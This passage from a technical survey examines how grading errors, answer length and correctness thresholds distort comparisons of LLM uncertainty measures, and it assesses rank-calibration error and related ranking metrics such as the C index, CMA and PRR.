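Let α be the share of "correct" labels that belong to right answers, and β the share of "incorrect" labels that belong to wrong ones. In a share αβ of the pairs that AUROC compares, both labels are true, and the measure orders the pair properly with a probability equal to its true AUROC. In a share (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are false, and the probability is one minus the true AUROC. In all other pairs the two answers are both right or both wrong, so the order is a coin toss. Adding these up and simplifying gives

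$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(\alpha+\beta-1)\,\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

The factor α + β − 1 depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every confidence measure. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the scorer mislabels a random 10% of each half. Then α and β are both 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. A measure with a true AUROC of 0.9 appears to have an AUROC of 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.8 appears to have 0.74. The better measure still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

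Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the same factor as 1 − 2p, where p is the chance of a wrong label, but they assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Random errors lower the factor more when a model is usually right. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the scorer again mislabels 10% of each group, the answers labelled "incorrect" include 9 right ones and 9 wrong ones. β falls to 0.5 and the factor to 0.49, so the two measures appear to have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65.

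The result assumes that, for every measure compared, the chance of a wrong label does not vary with confidence among right answers or among wrong answers. The labels must also be better than chance (α + β > 1), and no two answers can have the same confidence. The formula describes expected values, so in a small sample random labelling errors can still reverse the ranking of two measures.

### Errors related to confidence

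An example with six invented answers shows how the comparison can go wrong. Answers a, b and c are right, and d, e and f are wrong. Measure L ranks them a, b, d, c, e, f from most to least confident, and measure M ranks them c, a, b, d, e, f. M ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but L puts the wrong answer d above the right answer c. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects one right answer.

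| Right answer rejected | AUROC of L | AUROC of M |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 1 |
| a | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| b | 0.75 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.75 |
| average of a, b and c | 0.79 | 0.88 |

If the scorer is equally likely to reject any of the three, M stays ahead on average, and both averages match the formula with α = 1 and β = 0.75. But suppose c is the only long answer among the three, and the scorer rejects it because of its length. L then looks perfect and M looks mediocre, because L wrongly gave c low confidence and the scorer wrongly rejected it.

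Santilli and colleagues conclude that measured AUROC is too high when the scorer tends to wrongly accept the answers a measure is confident about, and too low in the opposite case. For the first case, their inequality proves only that measured AUROC is higher than it would be with equally frequent errors unrelated to confidence, and that value is itself below the true AUROC. A mild tendency of this kind can therefore leave a measure's AUROC too low and still give it an advantage over its competitors, so the conclusion about rankings still holds.

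A scorer doesn't normally use the confidence value, and most confidence measures don't use the scorer's output, so any connection between them has to come from the question or the answer. The best-documented source is length. Santilli and colleagues also suggest rare words, which could both make a model less certain and reduce the overlap with the reference answer.

### The effect of answer length

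Sequence likelihood and ROUGE-L F1 both fall as an answer gets longer. For example, "Bruce" and "The name of the mechanical shark in Jaws was Bruce" are both correct replies to the same question. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the one-word reply has a likelihood of 0.9 and the ten-word reply has a likelihood of 0.35. Their ROUGE-L F1 scores against the reference answer "Bruce" are 1 and 0.18.

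With a correctness threshold of 0.3, the long reply is labelled incorrect and the short one correct. Sequence likelihood gets full credit for ranking the short reply higher, although it does so only because that reply has fewer tokens. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both replies, so a measure based on it gets half credit for a tie.

A scorer that penalises length may even lower the AUROC of some length-adjusted measures. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that, on translation, summarisation and maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's sequence likelihood made long outputs look less certain, as expected. Perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the average entropy per token made long outputs look more certain. If the same holds for quiz answers, such a scorer raises the AUROC of sequence likelihood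 and lowers that of perplexity, and both changes shift the comparison in favour of sequence likelihood.

To see whether such effects change real comparisons, Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven scorers on four models and four datasets. The models were Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. The datasets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD. For each measure, they changed only the scorer, keeping the answers and confidence values fixed, and averaged AUROC over models and datasets.

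The ranking of the confidence measures changed with the scorer. Sequence likelihood, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) moved the most. The LLM judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall agreed best with human judgement, and the ranking varied less across these scorers.

Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length, in tokens and in characters, as a confidence measure. It was competitive under the word-based and embedding scorers but came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. The answers were the same under every scorer, so much of length's apparent success must have come from the grading.

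*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes a similar comparison, grading the same answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, along with each uncertainty measure's correlation with answer length for that model. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from the model's internal states.

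| Measure | Correlation with length | AUROC, ROUGE-L at 0.3 | AUROC, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.89 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | −0.42 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | −0.75 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.31 | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth under ROUGE-L and first under the judge. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowers the scores of eRank and EigenScore, the two measures most closely tied to length, by more than 0.2. The score for length-normalised entropy, which falls as answers get longer, drops the least. Perplexity's score drops the most even though perplexity is also negatively correlated with length, so length can't be the only cause.

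The same paper tests the effect of length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, although the answers contained no new information.

### When length is a real signal

Wrong answers may really be longer, so a strong result for length doesn't prove that the grading is biased. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length stayed competitive even under the LLM judge. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC averaged 0.693 over three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last under their judge.

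The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, whose length depends partly on how much of the question the model repeats. The other study asked for concise answers, so extra words were more likely to be hedging or elaboration. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by trying both prompts on the same models.

Output length also helps distinguish correct from incorrect answers in newer models that reason extensively before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended maths, where harder problems need longer solutions, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Other signals can be informative mainly because they track length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on one set of maths problems,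 but only 0.474 after a correction for length.

Some researchers now check how well their measures work among answers of similar length. In *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of cooperating language models, the AUROC of length fell from 0.66 to 0.56 when questions were compared only within the same quarter of the length distribution. The ranking of the methods didn't change, though the new method's lead over the best competitor narrowed from 12 points to 8. *U-Space* (2026) tests recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on TriviaQA and three harder datasets. The length of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.69, one point below the best existing method, but this fell to 0.52 when length was controlled for.

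Such checks show how much information a measure adds beyond length, but they also remove any real relationship between length and correctness. If a measure's AUROC falls under them, its earlier score may have come from biased grading, or length may be legitimate evidence of correctness. Vashurin and colleagues try to keep the legitimate part. They fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and subtract it. Where quality really varies with length, they fit a second line to quality and add that trend back. This works only if the quality scores are sound, because scores from ROUGE-L F1 would bring the grading bias back too. Regrading a sample of the answers by hand is a more direct way to tell grading bias from legitimate evidence.

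### A comparison with human labels

Ilia and Aziz published such a comparison in October 2026. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. One researcher labelled all the answers by hand. The other relabelled two of the twelve sets of 100 answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions.

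They then calculated the AUROC of seven confidence measures with the human labels as the standard, and again with each automated scorer. The measures were sequence likelihood with and without length normalisation, entropy, semantic entropy, P(True), verbalised confidence and semantic confidence, which is the share of ten sampled answers that don't contradict the model's main answer.

Ilia and Aziz grouped the scorers by their F1 against the human labels into good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). The table shows three of the seven measures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. In this setting, ROUGE-L is in the good group at a threshold of 0.1 and in the medium group at 0.3. Each cell gives the average AUROC over the scorers in the group, followed by the average rank.

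| Measure | Human labels | Good scorers | Medium scorers | Bad scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.92 (1) | 0.81 (2.3) | 0.70 (4.3) | 0.73 (4.4) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 (4) | 0.73 (4.2) | 0.73 (3.5) | 0.78 (3.6) |
| Semantic confidence | 0.69 (7) | 0.62 (6.8) | 0.64 (6.0) | 0.68 (5.8) |

Verbalised confidence was clearly the best measure by the human labels, but under the medium scorers its average AUROC was lower than semantic entropy's. A researcher who used one of those scorers could easily have discarded the best measure. The group averages don't show the exact result for ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3.

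Random errors can't explain the change, because they would shrink every measure's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, even in an average over several scorers. Under the medium scorers, that distance fell by about half for verbalised confidence (from 0.42 to 0.20) but by only about a tenth for semantic entropy (from 0.26 to 0.23). Under the bad scorers, it rose slightly for semantic entropy.

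Ilia and Aziz emphasise that labelling errors hurt the most informative measures most. Their results show this, but random errors alone would produce part of the pattern, because they lower a score far above 0.5 more than one close to it. The researchers also picked the best and worst of seven measures using only 100 answers, so luck probably raised the best score and lowered the worst. Changing the labels also cannot move the top measure up in rank or the bottom one down.

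The samples of 100 answers are also small. If 70 of the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.05, and an AUROC of 0.92 has one of about 0.03. The drop of 0.22 for verbalised confidence is much larger than these errors, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Ilia and Aziz found similar patterns when they repeatedly drew 20 questions from their data, but this reuses the same answers and can't replace new ones.

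In the published figures, the bad scorers usually raised the AUROC of sequence likelihood and lowered that of verbalised confidence and P(True), in which the model assesses its own answer. The figures cover the best, middle and worst measure for each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Sequence likelihood, with or without normalisation, appears nine times, and its AUROC rose in eight of them. Verbalised confidence and P(True) appear ten times, and their AUROC fell in eight.

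For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the bad scorers included exact matching and BLEU with a threshold of 0.6. Such strict rules act like a high threshold, so the pattern agrees with the earlier threshold sweeps, in which likelihood looked better as the threshold rose. This evidence is tentative because a strict rule may accept only a few of 100 answers, which makes the AUROC unstable.

### False positives and false negatives

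A scorer makes a false negative when it labels a right answer incorrect, as with the long sentence about Bruce, and a false positive when it labels a wrong answer correct, as with "B and F" for the two musical notes. Ilia and Aziz trace how each kind of error changes the pairs that AUROC compares.

| Mislabelled answer | Other answer in the pair | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | right, labelled correct | counts, but shouldn't |
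| False negative | wrong, labelled incorrect | should count, but doesn't |
| False positive | wrong, labelled incorrect | counts, but shouldn't |
| False positive | right, labelled correct | should count, but doesn't |
| False negative | false positive | counts in the wrong direction |

Labelling errors favour a confidence measure when its scores agree with the wrong labels. If a correct answer is labelled incorrect (a false negative), the error helps a measure that gave the answer low confidence and hurts one that gave it high confidence. If an incorrect answer is labelled correct (a false positive), the error helps a measure that gave the answer high confidence. These effects can cancel out if a measure gains from some errors about as much as it loses from others.

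Raising the correctness threshold removes some false positives but adds false negatives. The correct ten-word reply about Bruce passes at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.1 but becomes a false negative at 0.3. The wrong reply "Outside of the penalty area", which scores 0.22, is a false positive at 0.1 but correctly fails at 0.3. Labelling errors may therefore favour a confidence measure at one threshold and count against it at the other, depending on the confidence it assigns to these two kinds of answer.

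Ilia and Aziz plotted the confidence values of mislabelled answers for the three scorers that agreed best with the human labels on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1, and two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B itself. ROUGE-L's errors roughly cancelled out for semantic entropy but hurt verbalised confidence. GPT-5.4-mini's errors seemed to hurt sequence likelihood more than ROUGE-L's did. Because these were the best scorers, the plots contain few mislabelled answers and are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring its size.

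### Why a high F1 is not enough

F1 combines the number of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 depends on false positives and false negatives only through their sum, and it doesn't take confidence into account. Scorers with the same F1 can therefore rank confidence measures differently.

Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, of which 50 are short and 10 long, and 40 wrong answers, of which 12 are short and 28 long. One scorer rejects the 10 long right answers, and another accepts the 12 short wrong answers. Neither makes any other errors, and both have an F1 of 0.91. The table compares a perfect confidence measure, which is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, with a measure that is high for short answers and low for long ones.

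| Labels | F1 | AUROC, perfect measure | AUROC, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Scorer that rejects long right answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Scorer that accepts short wrong answers | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Under both scorers, the perfect measure loses nearly all of its 0.23 lead over length, and under one of them length scores higher. An F1 of 0.91 would be good by Ilia and Aziz's standards.

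Their own data show the same weakness. They compared the ranking of the seven measures under each scorer with the ranking under human labels, using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top positions. Scorers with a higher F1 generally came closer to the human ranking, but scorers with nearly the same F1 could differ considerably in how close they came, even when their F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9.

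Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much the choice of scorer and threshold can favour a particular confidence measure. Answer length was among the three best measures in 31% of their question-answering comparisons when they judged correctness by the average of several LLM judges, and in 56% when they picked the scorer and threshold that most favoured it. For a measure based on the least likely token in the answer, the same change raised the figure from 13% to 50%.

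Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a scorer on the comparison it will be used for, by calculating each measure's AUROC on the same answers, once with human labels and once with automated ones. This takes no more annotation than an ordinary agreement check, but it is less precise. A hundred labelled answers can reveal a reversal as large as the one for verbalised confidence, but detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.02 between two measures would take thousands.

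## Can confidence be judged by ranking alone, without a threshold?

Researchers can avoid the correctness threshold by using the correctness score directly and testing only whether more confident answers score higher on average. Huang and colleagues proposed this test, called rank-calibration, in the same paper as their threshold sweeps. It works for confidence measures on any scale, but it doesn't measure much of what users want to know about confidence, and its results still depend on how answers are scored.

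### How rank-calibration works

Huang and colleagues start with an uncertainty measure U, for which low values should go with good answers. They define the regression function as the average correctness score A of all answers with the same uncertainty u:

$$\mathrm{reg}(u)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U=u]$$

Ideally, this average falls steadily as u rises. The most certain 10% of answers are then also the 10% with the highest expected scores. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average departure from this match:

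$$\mathrm{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Bigl|\Pr_{U'}\bigl(\mathrm{reg}(U')\ge\mathrm{reg}(U)\bigr)-\Pr_{U'}\bigl(U'\le U\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Here U and U′ are the uncertainties of two random answers. The first probability is the share of answers whose expected score is at least as high as the first answer's, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is no higher than U. For a confidence measure C, the condition U′ ≤ U becomes C′ ≥ C.

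The regression function is unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by sorting the answers by uncertainty and dividing them into 20 bins of equal size. They calculate each bin's mean uncertainty and mean correctness score, then compare the bin with all the others.

Four bins are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that their mean scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, in order of rising uncertainty.

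| Bin | Mean score | Other bins with an equal or higher score | Other bins with equal or lower uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The average gap is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, so the estimated RCE is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the second and third bins changed places, the estimated RCE would be 0.

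An indication diagram shows where the errors lie. It has one bar per bin, ordered from lowest to highest uncertainty. Each bar's height is the bin's percentile by mean score. For a rank-calibrated measure, the bars descend along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In the example, the second bar is too low because the measure assigns those answers too little uncertainty relative to their scores. The third is too high because the measure assigns too much.

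### The link to ordinary calibration

For binary correctness, where every score is 0 or 1, Huang and colleagues prove that exactly one strictly decreasing function, the regression function, converts an uncertainty measure with an RCE of zero into a perfectly calibrated confidence. They also prove the converse, that any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence is rank-calibrated. A rank-calibrated measure therefore already orders answers correctly, and only its values need converting to calibrated confidences.

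Even with the theorem, a low RCE doesn't guarantee a low ECE. A further proposition establishes that for any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. The proof constructs measures that are unrelated to correctness. For example, suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and 60% of its answers are right at every confidence level. The ECE is only 0.1, but the RCE is 0.5.

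The same construction can produce the opposite result. Suppose 80% of answers are right at every confidence level, and 90% of answers have a confidence of 0.5, 5% have 0.4 and 5% have 0.6. The ECE is 0.3, but the RCE is only 0.09, although confidence still gives no information about which answers are right. The RCE is low because most answers have the same confidence, so there is little ranking to get wrong.

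### Results for GPT-3.5-turbo

Huang and colleagues calculated RCE for GPT-3.5-turbo on four datasets. The table shows their results with ROUGE-L as the scorer and a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the same data). The degree measure is one minus the average similarity among sampled answers. Eccentricity measures how widely the samples spread around a common centre in a graph of their similarities.

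| Measure | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.038 ± 0.007 | 0.034 ± 0.009 | 0.037 ± 0.010 | 0.056 ± 0.010 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 ± 0.009 | 0.052 ± 0.008 | 0.100 ± 0.011 | 0.113 ± 0.022 |
| Degree | 0.126 ± 0.019 | 0.048 ± 0.011 | 0.270 ± 0.023 | 0.130 ± 0.022 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.151 ± 0.022 | 0.222 ± 0.025 | 0.278 ± 0.045 |
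| Verbalised confidence | 0.181 ± 0.026 | 0.487 ± 0.006 | 0.168 ± 0.035 | 0.289 ± 0.046 |

With 20 bins and no ties, multiplying RCE by 19 gives the average number of places a bin is out of order. On TriviaQA, this average is 0.7 for negative log-likelihood and 2.9 for eccentricity, a difference far larger than the error bars.

Likelihood has the lowest RCE on all four datasets, but not for every model. For Llama-2-7b, its RCE on TriviaQA is 0.206 ± 0.020, compared with 0.026 ± 0.005 for the degree measure.

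The indication diagram for eccentricity on TriviaQA shows that the measure gives high uncertainty to many good answers, and the printed examples suggest why. In nearly all of about 50 printed examples, including the correct "Bruce" and the incorrect "Brad Pitt", the answer's eccentricity is at least as high as that of 99.9% of all answers. A large group of answers probably has almost the same eccentricity, so the measure can't separate right from wrong within that group.

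### Lowering RCE with histogram binning

Recalibration can lower RCE only if it changes the order of the answers or gives some of them the same uncertainty value. Huang and colleagues used histogram binning, which replaces each uncertainty value with the mean correctness score of its bin. They calculated these means on half of each dataset and tested the result on the other half. The table shows the effect on semantic entropy.

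| Dataset and scorer | RCE before | RCE after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | 0.059 ± 0.009 | 0.026 ± 0.007 |
| TriviaQA, METEOR | 0.209 ± 0.012 | 0.047 ± 0.014 |
| SQuAD, ROUGE-L | 0.100 ± 0.011 | 0.037 ± 0.008 |
| Meadow, ROUGE-L | 0.113 ± 0.022 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

The improvement is large in every row, but the method requires scored answers from the same dataset, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that it carries over to others. The method also fits confidence to whichever answers the scorer rates highly. The largest drop comes with METEOR, so the new confidence values may partly predict METEOR's errors.

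Huang and colleagues argue that two common recalibration methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, can't improve rank-calibration because they preserve order. This is true of Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, but isotonic regression gives neighbouring groups a shared value when they are out of order. In the four-bin example, it would assign 0.55 to both middle bins. The two bins would then be tied, and by the definition of RCE the measure's error on those data would be 0.

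### Errors that RCE ignores

RCE counts how many places a bin is out of order but not how much the scores differ. If the mean scores in the example were 0.8, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.2, the RCE would still be 1/6. It would also be 1/6 if they were 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, although the misordering would matter much more to a user in the second case.

For the same reason, a perfect RCE doesn't show that a measure is useful. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and accuracy in the four bins is 62%, 61%, 60% and 59%. The RCE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.51. If accuracy is instead 95%, 80%, 50% and 17%, the RCE and overall accuracy are unchanged, but the AUROC is 0.85.

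RCE also can't detect uniform overconfidence. A model might state confidences of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% for four equal groups of answers and be right 60%, 45%, 30% and 15% of the time. Its RCE is 0 and its ECE is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that AUROC has the same weakness.

Even with a good ranking, a developer still has to choose a cut-off for accepting answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tested cut-offs with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. For most measures, a cut-off chosen on one part of TriviaQA worked well on another. Errors grew when the cut-off came from other datasets, and were largest when it came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A measure that ranks answers poorly can still have a stable cut-off. Eccentricity was one of only three measures with consistently small errors, even though it had some of the highest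 RCEs in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

RCE values are also hard to interpret. By the exact definition, a continuous measure unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 1/2, and so does one that ranks every answer backwards. The binned estimate separates these cases. With 20 bins, a random order gives an average of 0.35, which may look like moderate performance, and a completely reversed order gives 0.53.

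### Bins, sample size and ties

The RCE depends on the number of bins. Merging the four bins in the example into two gives mean scores of 0.65 and 0.4, which are in the right order, so the RCE falls from 1/6 to 0. But with many small bins, chance differences can put neighbouring bins in the wrong order.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for ECE, where using too few bins underestimates the error and using too many overestimates it. The paper proposes rankECE, which avoids bins by comparing examples with neighbouring predicted probabilities. Despite its name, rankECE measures ordinary calibration, not rank-calibration.

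Huang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by calculating RCE on part of the TriviaQA data, always with 20 bins. They describe the results as fairly stable, but the estimates fall as the sample grows.

| Share of TriviaQA used | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| 40% | 0.048 | 0.090 | 0.153 |
| 80% | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.145 |
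| 100% | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 |

On a fifth of the data, the three measures keep the same order as on all of it, but semantic entropy's RCE is two thirds higher. Noise in the bin averages would produce this pattern. RCEs are therefore hard to compare between datasets of different sizes, such as Meadow, with 50 abstracts per bin, and TriviaQA, with about 566 questions.

Ties can cause a much larger estimation error. A model that always states 70% confidence has an RCE of exactly 0 under the definition, because it never ranks one answer above another, but its binned estimate is 0.5. Equal-sized bins split the tied answers arbitrarily, so all bins have the same confidence while their mean scores differ by chance.

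Verbalised confidence has an RCE of 0.487 on NQ-Open, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. This might be because GPT-3.5-turbo gave nearly every answer the same round figure, which would keep the estimate close to 0.5 in every bootstrap sample. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the stated values repeat, so this is a guess. They also acknowledge that they did not optimise the prompt for verbalised confidence and that the binned estimate lacks a thorough statistical analysis.

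### Other ranking measures without a threshold

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, offer two alternatives that avoid bins. The C index, which comes from medical statistics, uses every pair of answers with different correctness scores. It is the share of these pairs in which the higher-scoring answer also has the higher confidence, with ties in confidence counting as half. Their own coefficient of monotone association (CMA) gives more weight to pairs ranked further apart by correctness score.

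Both measures equal AUROC when the scores are binary. Both are 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is partly backwards. If the correctness scores are continuous, CMA is also a weighted average of AUROC over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CMA}=6\int_0^1\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the share of answers that a threshold labels incorrect, and AUROC_α is the AUROC at that threshold. A threshold that labels half the answers incorrect gets nearly three times the weight of one that labels a tenth incorrect. CMA uses a fixed weighting of all thresholds instead of a single chosen one.

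Another option, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), adapts AUARC to graded answers by tracking the average correctness score instead of accuracy. It scales the result so that 0 means a random ranking and 1 means a perfect ranking.

The earlier example, in which two confidence measures change places, shows how these metrics differ. The four answers scored 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Measure X swapped the middle two, and measure Y swapped the top two.

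| Metric | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, τ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AUROC, τ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| RCE, one answer per bin (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C index | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CMA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PRR | 0.90 | 0.59 |

RCE, the C index and CMA all give X and Y the same score, because X and Y each have one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. PRR gives X a higher score because the most confident answer stays in the set longest, and that answer scores 1 in X but only 0.6 in Y. Researchers who drop the threshold therefore still have to decide which ranking errors matter most.

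Walz and colleagues applied CMA to Huang and colleagues' data and found it only loosely related to RCE. For GPT-3.5-turbo with ROUGE-L, the RCE of likelihood is almost the same on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD (0.038, 0.034 and 0.037), but its CMA is 0.783, 0.739 and 0.650. The bins are about equally well ordered on all three datasets, but confidence is much less informative on SQuAD. For Llama-2-7b-chat on SQuAD, likelihood has a low RCE of 0.052 but a CMA of 0.559, which is not far above random.

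CMA also makes some differences look smaller than RCE does. On TriviaQA, the RCE of eccentricity is four times that of likelihood, while their CMAs are 0.749 and 0.783. Walz and colleagues consider CMA and the C index easier to interpret than RCE, mainly because 0.5 always corresponds to random confidence. But neither measure detects uniform overconfidence because, like RCE, both use only the order of the confidence values.

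### Later uses of RCE

RCE appears in general surveys of the field, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also lists it, but describes it as a difference between an uncertainty value and an expected accuracy. That description is closer to ECE, since RCE compares only ranks. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applies RCE to machine-written medical reports.

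*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RCE to compare 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, with three open models from 2023. The paper uses RCE because it can compare measures on different scales and keep graded scores.

Only one of the four tasks, LongWiki, has graded scores. Models write long answers about Wikipedia topics, and a language model checks each claim against retrieved passages. The score combines the share of claims that the passages support with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32. Agnimo and colleagues had to apply a threshold of 0.5 to this score to calculate AUROC, but used the score directly for RCE and PRR. The other three tasks have binary labels, so RCE helps only with the different scales in those tasks.

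### Dependence on the scorer

Removing the threshold doesn't remove errors in the correctness scores. The table compares two scorers on the same GPT-3.5-turbo answers to TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1.0. The RCEs come from Huang and colleagues and the CMAs from Walz and colleagues.

| Measure | RCE, ROUGE-L | RCE, METEOR | CMA, ROUGE-L | CMA, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
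| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.645 |
| Degree | 0.126 | 0.131 | 0.780 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.749 | 0.662 |

Semantic entropy's RCE is less than half the degree measure's under ROUGE-L (0.059 against 0.126) but much higher under METEOR (0.209 against 0.131). Both differences are about three times their combined standard deviation, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. CMA shows the same reversal, with likelihood and semantic entropy having the two highest CMA values under ROUGE-L and the two lowest under METEOR.

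One possible cause is that METEOR penalizes one-word answers, halving the score of even an exact match. Likelihood and Huang and colleagues' version of semantic entropy both use the probability of the whole answer, which tends to be higher for short answers. If many correct one-word answers fall in the low-uncertainty bins, METEOR lowers the average scores of those bins, and the two measures appear to rank answers poorly. The degree measure and eccentricity depend instead on how similar the samples are, and their RCEs hardly change.

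This explanation is an inference, and the printed examples don't clearly support it. "Quelch", "Pinza" and "Goldtrail" are correct one-word answers, yet their semantic entropy is higher than that of most other answers. But the printed examples lean towards uncertain answers, so they may not be typical. Giving every exact match a METEOR score of 1 and recalculating the RCEs would test the explanation directly.

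Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of uncertainty measures is robust to the choice of scorer, although they allow for exceptions. As evidence, they report RCEs for likelihood on TriviaQA of 0.065, 0.054, 0.037 and 0.039 under BERT similarity, METEOR, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1. In their full table, however, these figures match the results for SQuAD. The TriviaQA results are 0.039, 0.146, 0.038 and 0.039, so the value under METEOR is almost four times as high as the others.

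One proposed way to handle the exceptions is to average each measure's rank over several settings and test whether the differences are significant. This makes the ranking more stable, but any faulty scorer's errors are included in the average.

RCE can also change when a different scorer keeps the answers in the same order but spaces their scores differently. Suppose one bin contains two answers that score 0.6, and another contains answers that score 1 and 0.1. The first bin has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.55. If a different scorer returned the squares of these scores, the means would be 0.36 and 0.505, and the second bin would rank higher. The C index and CMA would not change, because they use only the order of the correctness scores.

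Ranking measures are therefore less sensitive to a scorer that is merely stricter or more lenient than to one that puts answers in the wrong order. Agnimo and colleagues saw this on LongWiki when they replaced the language model that checked the claims. The new model marked fewer answers as unsupported but ranked their quality in much the same order, and the comparison of uncertainty measures hardly changed. METEOR, by contrast, scores the wrong reply "B and F" higher than the right reply "Bruce". Human grades could show which scorer ranks the confidence measures more accurately, but Huang and colleagues had no budget to collect them.

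## Can confidence be compared with a degree of correctness?

Researchers can calculate calibration error without a threshold by comparing confidence with the correctness score itself. For squared error, this is equivalent to averaging over all thresholds. The comparison only makes sense if the confidence value refers to a degree of correctness, and a 70% probability that an answer is correct is not a prediction that its similarity score will be 0.7.

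Unlike RCE and other ranking measures, this approach uses the confidence values as well as their order, so it can detect uniform overconfidence.

### Graded ECE and graded squared error

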